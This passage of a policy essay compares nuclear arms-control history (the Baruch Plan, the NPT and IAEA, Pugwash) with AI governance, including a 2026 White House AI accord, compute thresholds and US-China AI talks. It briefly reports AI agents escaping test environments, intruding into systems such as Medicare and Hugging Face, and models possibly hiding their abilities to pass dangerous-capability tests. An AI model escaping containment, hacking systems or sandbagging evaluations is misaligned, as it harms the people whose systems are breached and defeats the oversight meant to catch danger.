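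OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. It probably contributed to the pause in training in August 2026, because OpenAI thought Astra might reach the framework's "critical" level for hacking. The attack on Hugging Face was another reason for the pause.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), sets out four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, partly to ensure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator will check it independently. A committee of independent directors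 will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose its own. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or to stop training if the result is bad.

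Companies had promised some of this before. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, including outside testing before release. Three years later, several of the same companies again promised to let outsiders check their work.

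The 2026 accord now has some deadlines. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor is good.

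The officials responsible for the accord have powers of their own. The government's new Super Intelligence Force includes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum calling Anthropic a threat. Ferguson's agency can sue companies that deceive their customers. It might have a case against a company that advertised an audit that never took place, but it would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers in a way that mattered to them. The government can also reward or punish the signers through contracts, as Anthropic has experienced. This gives companies a reason to please the administration, which may or may not make their models safer.

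Competition law could make it harder for the signers to cooperate. They plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies, alleging that they coordinated to slow development. The NIH could impose the same rules on every laboratory without asking rivals to make agreements with each other.

### The case for rules that can change

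A code that is easy to change is useful while people are still learning about a technology. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1978, after further research suggested that most of the work was less dangerous than scientists had feared. A detailed law passed in 1975 might have kept the unnecessary restrictions in place for many years. AI changes faster than biology did, and a test that reveals a dangerous ability in one year's models may be useless for the next year's.

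Codes can also serve as a basis for legislation. Fadi Chehadé, a technology executive, argues in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy* (2024) that scientists should write the rules for AI first and that governments should turn them into law only when necessary. He thinks governments are too slow to regulate AI well and companies are too eager for profit. He proposes a meeting of no more than two dozen independent AI scientists from the main countries, modeled on the Pugwash conferences.

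Asilomar supports part of his argument, because the scientists' rules became conditions for funding within about sixteen months. Japan's three principles were more ambitious, yet they became law in under two years. But government money and an act of parliament made those rules effective. Pugwash supports his argument less, because its members helped governments negotiate arms control and had no rules of their own for governments to adopt.

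The reason for changing a code also matters. The NIH loosened its rules when the evidence suggested the danger was smaller. Google and Anthropic loosened theirs mainly because of competition, and neither claimed that weapons or advanced AI had become less dangerous. Anthropic at least announced the change, which is better than secretly breaking a promise it had left in place.

A voluntary code can delay a law as well as prepare for one. The signers of the accord agreed only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, contains many of the same principles as the accord. A company that opposes the bill can now argue that the accord makes the bill unnecessary.

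California's law on frontier AI combines a code of conduct with a penalty. Large developers must write their own safety frameworks, as several already did voluntarily, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from those that don't follow them. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is too small to deter a breach worth $50 million to the company, even if the state is certain to notice. But it gives companies a legal reason to keep their promises, in addition to conscience and publicity, and legislators could raise it without writing the technical rules themselves.

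## Why did international control fail in 1946, and what worked later?

California can fine a developer that ignores its own safety framework, but it has little power over a laboratory in Shanghai. Governments have to agree on any rules that cover every country. In 1946 the United States proposed rules for atomic energy that went further than any arms treaty since, and the Soviet Union rejected them. Two decades later the two governments agreed on a much more modest arrangement, which has lasted.

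### An authority that would own the mines

In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, began chairing a committee to decide what the United States should propose to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He gave the technical work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. Oppenheimer, one of the five, wrote most of their report, which the State Department published on 28 March.

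The consultants decided that letting each country run its own nuclear industry under inspection was unlikely to work. An enrichment plant looks much the same whether its owner wants reactor fuel or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess a government's intentions or measure its uranium so precisely that nobody could remove a few kilograms unnoticed. They would also need to know as much as the engineers they were watching, and few people with that knowledge would want to spend their careers as inspectors.

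So the consultants divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. Only an international Atomic Development Authority could carry out the dangerous ones, which included mining uranium, enriching it and producing plutonium. Countries could still do safe work, such as running small research reactors or making isotopes for medicine. An inspector who found a government running its own enrichment plant wouldn't need to ask what it was for, because running one at all would break the agreement.

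The Authority would spread its plants around the world. A government could still seize the ones on its territory, but it would need perhaps a year to make bombs, and other countries would have plants on their territory too. The consultants relied on this warning time instead of on punishment. They were too optimistic that the Authority could "denature" fuel by mixing in other isotopes to make it useless for bombs. Denaturing works for uranium until someone enriches it again, but it doesn't work reliably for plutonium.

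### Baruch's penalties and Gromyko's answer

Truman accepted the report in general and chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought an agreement without penalties was worthless. In his speech on 14 June, he demanded swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with his own plan.

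| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns or leases them | The Authority owns or manages them | Each country runs its own |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in stages | The United States gives them up once controls work | Every country destroys its bombs within three months |
| Checking | The Authority runs the plants and looks for secret ones | The same, with unrestricted inspection | No foreign inspectors at first |
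| A violation | Other countries get a warning | The violator faces punishment that nobody can veto | Each government punishes offenders under its own laws |

Acheson and Lilienthal disliked Baruch's changes. If a great power started building bombs, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules were. Removing the veto would therefore add little security. It also gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, because the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations at the time, so the Soviet Union depended on its veto.

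In the last days of December 1946, the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In 1947 the Soviet government accepted periodic inspection of declared plants but still opposed international ownership. It vetoed the majority's plan in the Security Council in June 1948.

### Explanations of the failure

The Soviet Union rejected international ownership, which came from the original Acheson–Lilienthal report, as well as Baruch's demands about penalties and the veto, which his critics blame for the failure. Stalin had given his bomb programme top priority in August 1945, before anyone had proposed either plan, and his government hid even ordinary industrial statistics. He would probably have rejected the Acheson–Lilienthal plan too, though nobody can be sure because the United States never formally offered it.

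Others doubt that the American government meant its offer. It went on making bombs during the negotiations and exploded one at Bikini less than three weeks after Baruch's speech. Truman told Baruch not to give up the weapon until the United States was certain nobody else could arm. Soviet officials could see the plan as a way to open their mines to foreigners and stop their research while the Americans kept the only bombs.

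Two sincere governments might also have failed, because each side's plan required the other to take the greater risk first. Suppose a government would gain G if both sides kept an agreement and lose L if it complied and the other side cheated. If p is the chance that the other side complies, signing is worthwhile only when pG > (1 − p)L, which means p > L/(G + L). If L is nine times G, the government has to be more than 90 percent sure that the other side will comply. Neither government was close to that sure in 1946. Inspection can make cheating less likely, and early warning can reduce the harm it does, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as a danger in themselves.

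Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the negotiations with AI in mind, found that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology is frightening enough, but that this support can be weak and partly cynical. Some American officials backed the plan because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse it and take the blame. In Zaidi and Dafoe's account, governments mostly improvised, without a grand strategy. These findings make it harder to blame Baruch or Stalin alone for the failure. They are also a reason not to take public endorsements of international AI control at face value.

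Niels Bohr had wanted to approach Stalin before anyone had an atomic bomb. By June 1946 the United States had used two, and the Americans and Soviets already saw each other's proposals as attempts to gain an advantage.

### A narrower bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of his proposal. Governments and companies own and run the mines and enrichment plants, and the Agency checks that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Lilienthal's consultants had rejected this arrangement as too weak.

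The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the Agency most of its inspection work. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to nuclear energy, and other members agree to help them with it where they can.

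The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 because neither had to trust the other with its security. Both kept their nuclear weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting them. The Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. Most of the inspections took place in countries without nuclear weapons.

Like auditors, inspectors start with the amount of nuclear material a plant had at the beginning of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there at the end. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". The Agency designs its checks around a "significant quantity", the amount someone might be able to make a bomb with, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

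The consultants' worry about measurement turned out to be reasonable. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel. A measurement uncertainty of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities. The Agency therefore also relies on cameras, seals and inspectors who stay at the plant.

### The treaty's record

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

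The treaty was only part of the reason more countries didn't build nuclear weapons. Many members never wanted a bomb, and others, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. But a government that was considering one risked being caught by inspectors and having suppliers cut off its nuclear industry. It also had less reason to fear its neighbours, because they had made the same promise. The treaty probably restrained some governments, though it is hard to say how many.

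The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq did join, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. But they discovered its large secret enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, even though some of it was at a site they had been visiting.

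In response to Iraq, the Agency's members drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997. It lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take samples of dust and soil, but only in countries that accept it.

North Korea was a different kind of failure, because inspection worked but didn't prevent a bomb. In 1992 the Agency's chemists found that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but it left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors also knew a great deal about Iran's enrichment plants, but they had no power to settle the dispute. Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025, and for months afterwards inspectors couldn't verify what had happened to the most highly enriched uranium.

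The Agency can report a violation to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. Baruch had wanted to prevent such vetoes. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

The nuclear-weapon states have only partly kept their own promise. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, but none of the five has given up its weapons. In November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, according to *APEC Summit* (2026), a recap by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This pledge is weaker than their governments' existing promise to negotiate.

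### Russell, Einstein and Pugwash

Scientists who wanted more than this had to find a way to talk to colleagues on the other side of the Cold War. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto at a press conference chaired by Joseph Rotblat. Albert Einstein had signed it a week before his death. Its eleven signers warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They called on governments to settle their disputes peacefully and on scientists to meet and assess the danger.

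No one has shown that the manifesto changed any government's policy. Its practical result was a conference in July 1957, when 22 participants from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a Nova Scotia village where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had offered to host them. More meetings followed, known as the Pugwash conferences.

Participants in the Pugwash meetings spoke privately and as individuals, so they could try out an idea without committing their governments. Soviet scientists couldn't attend without official approval, and Western critics suspected them of repeating propaganda. But those with approval could also take an argument home to people in power. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, six American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to monitor underground tests. The Soviet government took up the idea, but the two sides still couldn't agree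 on inspections, and the 1963 test ban didn't cover underground tests.

### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

Pugwash's best claim to influence concerns missile defence. In January 1964 two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, argued at a Pugwash conference in India that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because the other side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Most Soviet participants found this strange, since defending a country seemed better to them than threatening to destroy another. The same year Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, started a smaller series of meetings with members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, where the argument continued.

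Premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected it in June 1967, when President Johnson and his defence secretary put it to him at a summit in New Jersey. A year later the Soviet government agreed to negotiate limits on both missiles and defences. The talks began in November 1969. By then, Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe's article had helped turn many senators against the American missile defence system. In May 1972 Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

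The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that the scientists' meetings helped change Soviet policy. The timing is consistent with this, and the Soviet government eventually accepted an argument that its own scientists had first heard from Americans. But it also had other reasons to change its policy, because its defences around Moscow were expensive and didn't work well, and it feared that the Americans would build better ones. Much of the evidence about the meetings comes from participants, who may overestimate the meetings' importance. The scientists probably made an agreement easier to reach by ensuring that both sides understood the reasoning behind it. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

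### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

American officials had long argued that a ban on underground tests was unsafe because the Soviet Union wouldn't allow proper monitoring. In May 1986 a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, tested this claim through an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. That July, American seismologists set up their first monitoring station within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. Frank von Hippel helped arrange the project with Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

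The Soviet Union had suspended testing the previous August, so the seismologists mostly recorded earthquakes and background noise. But they learned how well the region's rock carries vibrations, which affects how small an explosion a distant station can detect. More importantly, they showed that Soviet authorities would let Americans install instruments near a secret military site.

In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests, though it soon dropped the demand. President Reagan kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987, so the monitoring didn't achieve its main aim. But in 1988 the two governments measured each other's explosions at their test sites, and a treaty they had signed in December 1987 let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile bases.

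Gorbachev had his own reasons for accepting inspection and might have allowed it without the seismologists. But the evidence for their influence is stronger than the evidence for the manifesto's, because they did something that American officials had said the Soviet Union wouldn't permit. They also needed only one government to agree, and they depended on a leader who wanted to show that he was serious.

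### From kilograms to chips

An agreement on AI would also need something for inspectors to count, and the usual candidate is compute. Belfield points out that some steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The number of chips a training run needs is the number of operations divided by the number one chip can perform in the time available. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

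- 100 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds
- 8.64 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 3.46 × 10²¹ operations per chip
- 10²⁶ ÷ 3.46 × 10²¹ ≈ 29,000 chips

A data centre with that many chips is large and draws tens of megawatts, so it is hard to hide. An inspector could compare the chips in the building with the manufacturer's sales records, but counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, and the inspector learns nothing else about the work.

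The threshold becomes less useful as training requires less compute. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by roughly a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match the 29,000-chip model with about 9,600 chips after one year, 3,200 after two and 1,100 after three. A developer could also use a tenth as many chips for ten times as long. Regulators could lower the threshold, but then they would have to check many more companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous. This is much less of a problem for plutonium, because physics sets a minimum amount for a bomb.

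An even bigger difference is that model weights can be copied. If someone steals 8 kilograms of plutonium, an inspector may notice that it is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A trillion weights at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Two servers with eight chips each can run the copy. If the developer publishes the weights, there is no theft to detect.

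Belfield replies that regulation should follow the frontier. He thinks a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is possible by 2030, which by the same arithmetic would take about 58 million of these chips, though later chips will be faster. A threshold that rises with the largest runs would keep covering the leading developers, which would help if the main danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before. But if the danger is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a virus, a rising threshold would eventually let everyone have it. Belfield says his proposals would be much less attractive if methods improved greatly or developers could spread training across many sites.

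### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the next month that he favoured the idea. Belfield has worked out a more detailed version, in which an International AI Agency would set safeguards and check that national regulators enforced them. Under a linked Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, this would offer countries useful technology in return for accepting limits.

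Some critics object that AI has no equivalent of plutonium for inspectors to count. Counting chips would partly solve this problem for large training runs, but not for copied models or for small models that better methods have made dangerous.

Others object that the most powerful countries would have to accept inspection themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't require inspections of the countries that already had the bomb, whereas an AI agency that couldn't inspect American and Chinese data centres would miss nearly all the frontier models. Supporters can point to the 1987 missile treaty, which let the Soviet Union and the United States inspect each other's bases. But by then the two governments had been negotiating over nuclear weapons for decades, and counting missiles reveals less than examining a competitor's most valuable software.

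The third difficulty is time. The Agency began work twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Additional Protocol came forty years after that. Belfield accepts that new AI institutions may take years or decades, but says governments can build them gradually from what they already have. In September 2024, he was counting on the government institutes that test AI, the international AI summits and American reporting rules for large training runs. President Trump has since revoked the order those rules were based on. An agency that only shared test methods and recorded incidents could start much sooner, but it would do much less.

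The offer of chips may also be losing its appeal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced the United States allows them to buy, because they were trying to develop their own (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). He thought they were probably many years behind. If they catch up, access to American chips will no longer give China a reason to accept inspection.

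Belfield also wants the AI agency to both promote and police AI. The American Atomic Energy Commission combined these roles badly. The International Atomic Energy Agency has managed better, partly because it mainly checks whether nuclear material is missing and leaves reactor licensing to national regulators. An AI agency that had to judge whether models were safe would face a conflict much more like the Commission's.

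### Scientists' dialogues on AI

AI researchers have deliberately copied Pugwash. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, bring together Western and Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines for AI systems. A system should not, for instance, copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Their statement cited Cold War scientific cooperation as a precedent.

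In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Governments are very unlikely to meet that deadline.

A little evidence suggests that these unofficial conversations reach officials. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experts from both countries had already discussed this in unofficial meetings. But it was also easy to agree on, because neither president wanted to hand over the decision.

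Several Pugwash members advised their governments on the weapons they were discussing, an advantage that the AI meetings mostly lack. Companies hold much of the detailed knowledge of frontier models, and their employees can't freely discuss it with foreign competitors. University scientists can say which abilities would be dangerous, but they often can't tell whether the newest models have them.

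### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but agreed on little. The two countries discussed AI again in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. He Lifeng, China's vice premier, and Bessent led that session, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

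Xi and Trump then agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the dialogue's subject as the risks and benefits of AI. The White House preferred the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The incident channel has a nuclear precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months later, the International Atomic Energy Agency's members adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of an accident that may spread radioactivity across its borders. They could agree quickly because the convention didn't require any country to give up a weapon or a reactor.

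A similar rule for AI would have to define an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent breaking into websites in either country would probably count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify under Triolo's definition but not under Chan's.

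Triolo also said that each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal law requiring this. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, and a direct line between Washington and Beijing wouldn't have sped that up. Other countries can detect radioactive fallout, but an AI agent may leave no sign of who sent it.

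玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to Chinese state television, predicted that the November talks would cover what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and the consequences of not reporting them. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level and that California could go first. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

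Sharing test methods would be real progress, because an incident report comes only after something has gone wrong. Abiri (2026) argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese magazine Caixin, that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Trump seems unlikely to agree to binding requirements. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, he said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

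Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China had objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a dispute over chips could easily interrupt it. But the trade talks also give it regular meetings and senior officials, which the Geneva meeting never led to.

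Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. An inspector can count missiles, but can't tell from outside whether an officer made a decision or just approved a model's recommendation.

聯合新聞網 reported that the next session was due on 27 November, and neither government seems to have published an account of it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve. He still considered the talks worthwhile because they could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

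## Where does the comparison with nuclear technology hold, and where does it fail?

Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, has reviewed 43 studies to see how scholars use nuclear history to think about AI. She searched two databases of journal articles, a preprint server and the wider web, combining "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "lessons from". She kept studies that were mainly about AI and drew on the nuclear case to make recommendations. She left out those that discussed the comparison without examining any nuclear history or theory, and those that only proposed extending existing treaties to AI weapons.

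The 43 studies cover four problems: the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Scholars who think the comparison is useless probably wouldn't write a study that draws recommendations from it, so we can't judge from these studies how widely scholars accept it. But Hatz also cites many critics, and her main argument is a reply to them.

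Hatz says the differences between AI and nuclear technology, a common objection to the comparison, matter mainly to someone who wants to copy a nuclear policy outright. She thinks the comparison can also supply concepts such as deterrence, warn against approaches that failed, and make bold proposals easier to discuss. For example, one group of scholars has revived the 1946 idea of international control because governments once took it seriously.

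### A defence that fits almost anything

Hatz counts a nuclear policy as a lesson whether or not it suits AI. By that standard the comparison can hardly fail, and neither could one with printing or aviation. A stricter test is whether we learn something from nuclear history that we would have missed by looking at AI alone. We don't need nuclear history to know that a thief can copy a file without removing the original. But the 1946 idea of banning whole activities, so that inspectors needn't guess a government's intentions, is less obvious and could help someone drafting an AI treaty.

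Borrowing a concept also requires the two situations to be more alike than Hatz suggests. One of her examples is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. They adapted it from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. In their version, a country would not pursue superintelligence on its own because its rivals could attack its data centres. But the two ideas depend on nearly opposite conditions. Mutual assured destruction worked because neither side could destroy all the other's missiles first, while the AI version requires each side to be able to find and wreck a rival's project in time.

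So a nuclear lesson is only as good as the conditions behind it, and we have to check those one by one.

### Scale and proof of harm

People most often compare AI with nuclear weapons because both might kill enormous numbers of people. The historian Adam Tooze points out, in a column published in Arabic in Al Bayan, that the nuclear arms race didn't threaten all of humanity until the hydrogen bomb of the 1950s. The Manhattan Project scientists briefly worried about igniting the atmosphere, but otherwise they were dealing with a weapon that could destroy a city. The 1949 debates about the hydrogen bomb are therefore a closer precedent for fears of extinction from AI than the 1945 debates about the atomic bomb.

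A possible catastrophe is a good reason to investigate before there is proof, as the physicists did in 1942, but it doesn't tell us what form the harm would take. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, compares AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the war. The commentary's examples of harm from AI are disinformation and faked media, which gradually erode trust. If most of the harm from AI is gradual, the baby-tooth survey is a better guide than arms control, because governments would need to measure slow damage rather than prevent a single launch.

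AI also hasn't caused a catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima. Denník Štandard's *British Foreign Secretary Warns of Hiroshima Moment for AI* reports that Yvette Cooper, the foreign secretary, wants international rules before one happens. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian summary of a Foreign Affairs article, says this will be difficult because AI incidents so far are unlikely to produce the steady political pressure that lasting oversight needs. AI agents have escaped from test environments at several companies, but these incidents are remote from most people's lives and have done no large-scale damage.

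Hiroshima didn't lead directly to nuclear control. Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it is too simple to say the shock convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Röhrlich notes that governments took more than a decade to create the Agency, and that several people involved thought the spread was unstoppable. In the meantime, the United States and the Soviet Union built thousands of bombs.

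Smaller, more specific shocks often led to specific rules. Fallout influenced the 1963 test ban, Iraq's secret programme led to the Additional Protocol, and Chernobyl led to a convention on reporting accidents. AI governance could develop in the same way, and after the Medicare intrusion, an Australian review suggested compulsory incident reporting. But making rules in response to shocks would be a slow way to prevent a catastrophe that might come without warning.

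### Peaceful and dangerous uses

The best-known technical objection to the comparison is that AI has no boundary between peaceful and harmful uses. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that nuclear technology has one. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and they say neither process has a peaceful purpose. US nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries rely on this distinction. By contrast, the same AI system might help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent.

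Röhrlich replies that governments negotiated the nuclear boundary and that it wasn't inherent in the technology. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been disputes about where that boundary lies. Governments settled on the safeguards they could agree to, which weren't always the most reliable.

The technical facts support her. Bomb-grade uranium also powers submarines and some research reactors, and Japan built its Rokkasho plant to separate plutonium for power stations. Even ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 5 percent uranium-235, has already had about 70 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach a bomb-grade 90 percent, by the standard formula. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. An ideal plant would discard about 860 of the others to reach 5 percent, and only about 130 more to reach 90 percent.

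But Röhrlich's reply leaves a difference between nuclear technology and AI. Negotiators could argue about whether Iran should stop enriching uranium at 3.67 percent or 20 percent because inspectors can measure the percentage. No equivalent measurement shows how dangerous an AI model is. Governments could agree on a substitute, such as a set of tests for dangerous abilities, but they would have to revise it constantly, and a model might pass by hiding what it can do.

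Other scholars want to create a boundary between military and civilian AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection of papers from Perry World House, calls traditional arms control ill-suited to AI that would match people across most mental work. It proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. Hatz describes a related idea, drawn from the 1987 missile treaty, that developers should design permitted and restricted systems to be easier to tell apart. The lack of a boundary is a serious obstacle to copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but these proposals suggest it may not be permanent.

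### Two rivals and a shared danger

The comparison is most convincing on rivalry. The United States and China each fear that the other will gain a decisive advantage, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Hatz finds that scholars mostly avoid calling this an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses, but the pressure on governments is similar.

Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, describes the AI rivalry using two games from Cold War strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be safer if neither raced. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the worst result is that neither swerves. Kluth thinks chicken fits AI better because it allows for accidents and loss of control.

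A driver who swerves in Chicken is safe, but a country that unilaterally stops developing AI could still suffer if its rival's system escaped control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would lose 10 units by falling behind and 1,000 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent if its rival races alone. If joining the race raises that chance to 5.5 percent, it adds an expected loss of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 units, less than the 10 lost by falling behind. If joining raises it to 10 percent, the added expected loss is 50 units, and the country would do better to stay out. Two governments could therefore agree that the danger is terrible and still race, because each considers only the danger it adds.

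This gives rivals a reason to make each other's technology safer. Klyman and Piliero cite permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They say the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, and quote Jason Matheny, a former American official who wants an equivalent for AI. But Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, found that sharing more complex safety technology took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI companies would therefore find it easier to share a test for dangerous behaviour than a monitoring system built into their own software.

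The Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to repeat for AI. In Boudreaux's account, which Hatz also reviews, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. China and the United States don't yet agree on what a stable balance in AI would be.

### Government property and private companies

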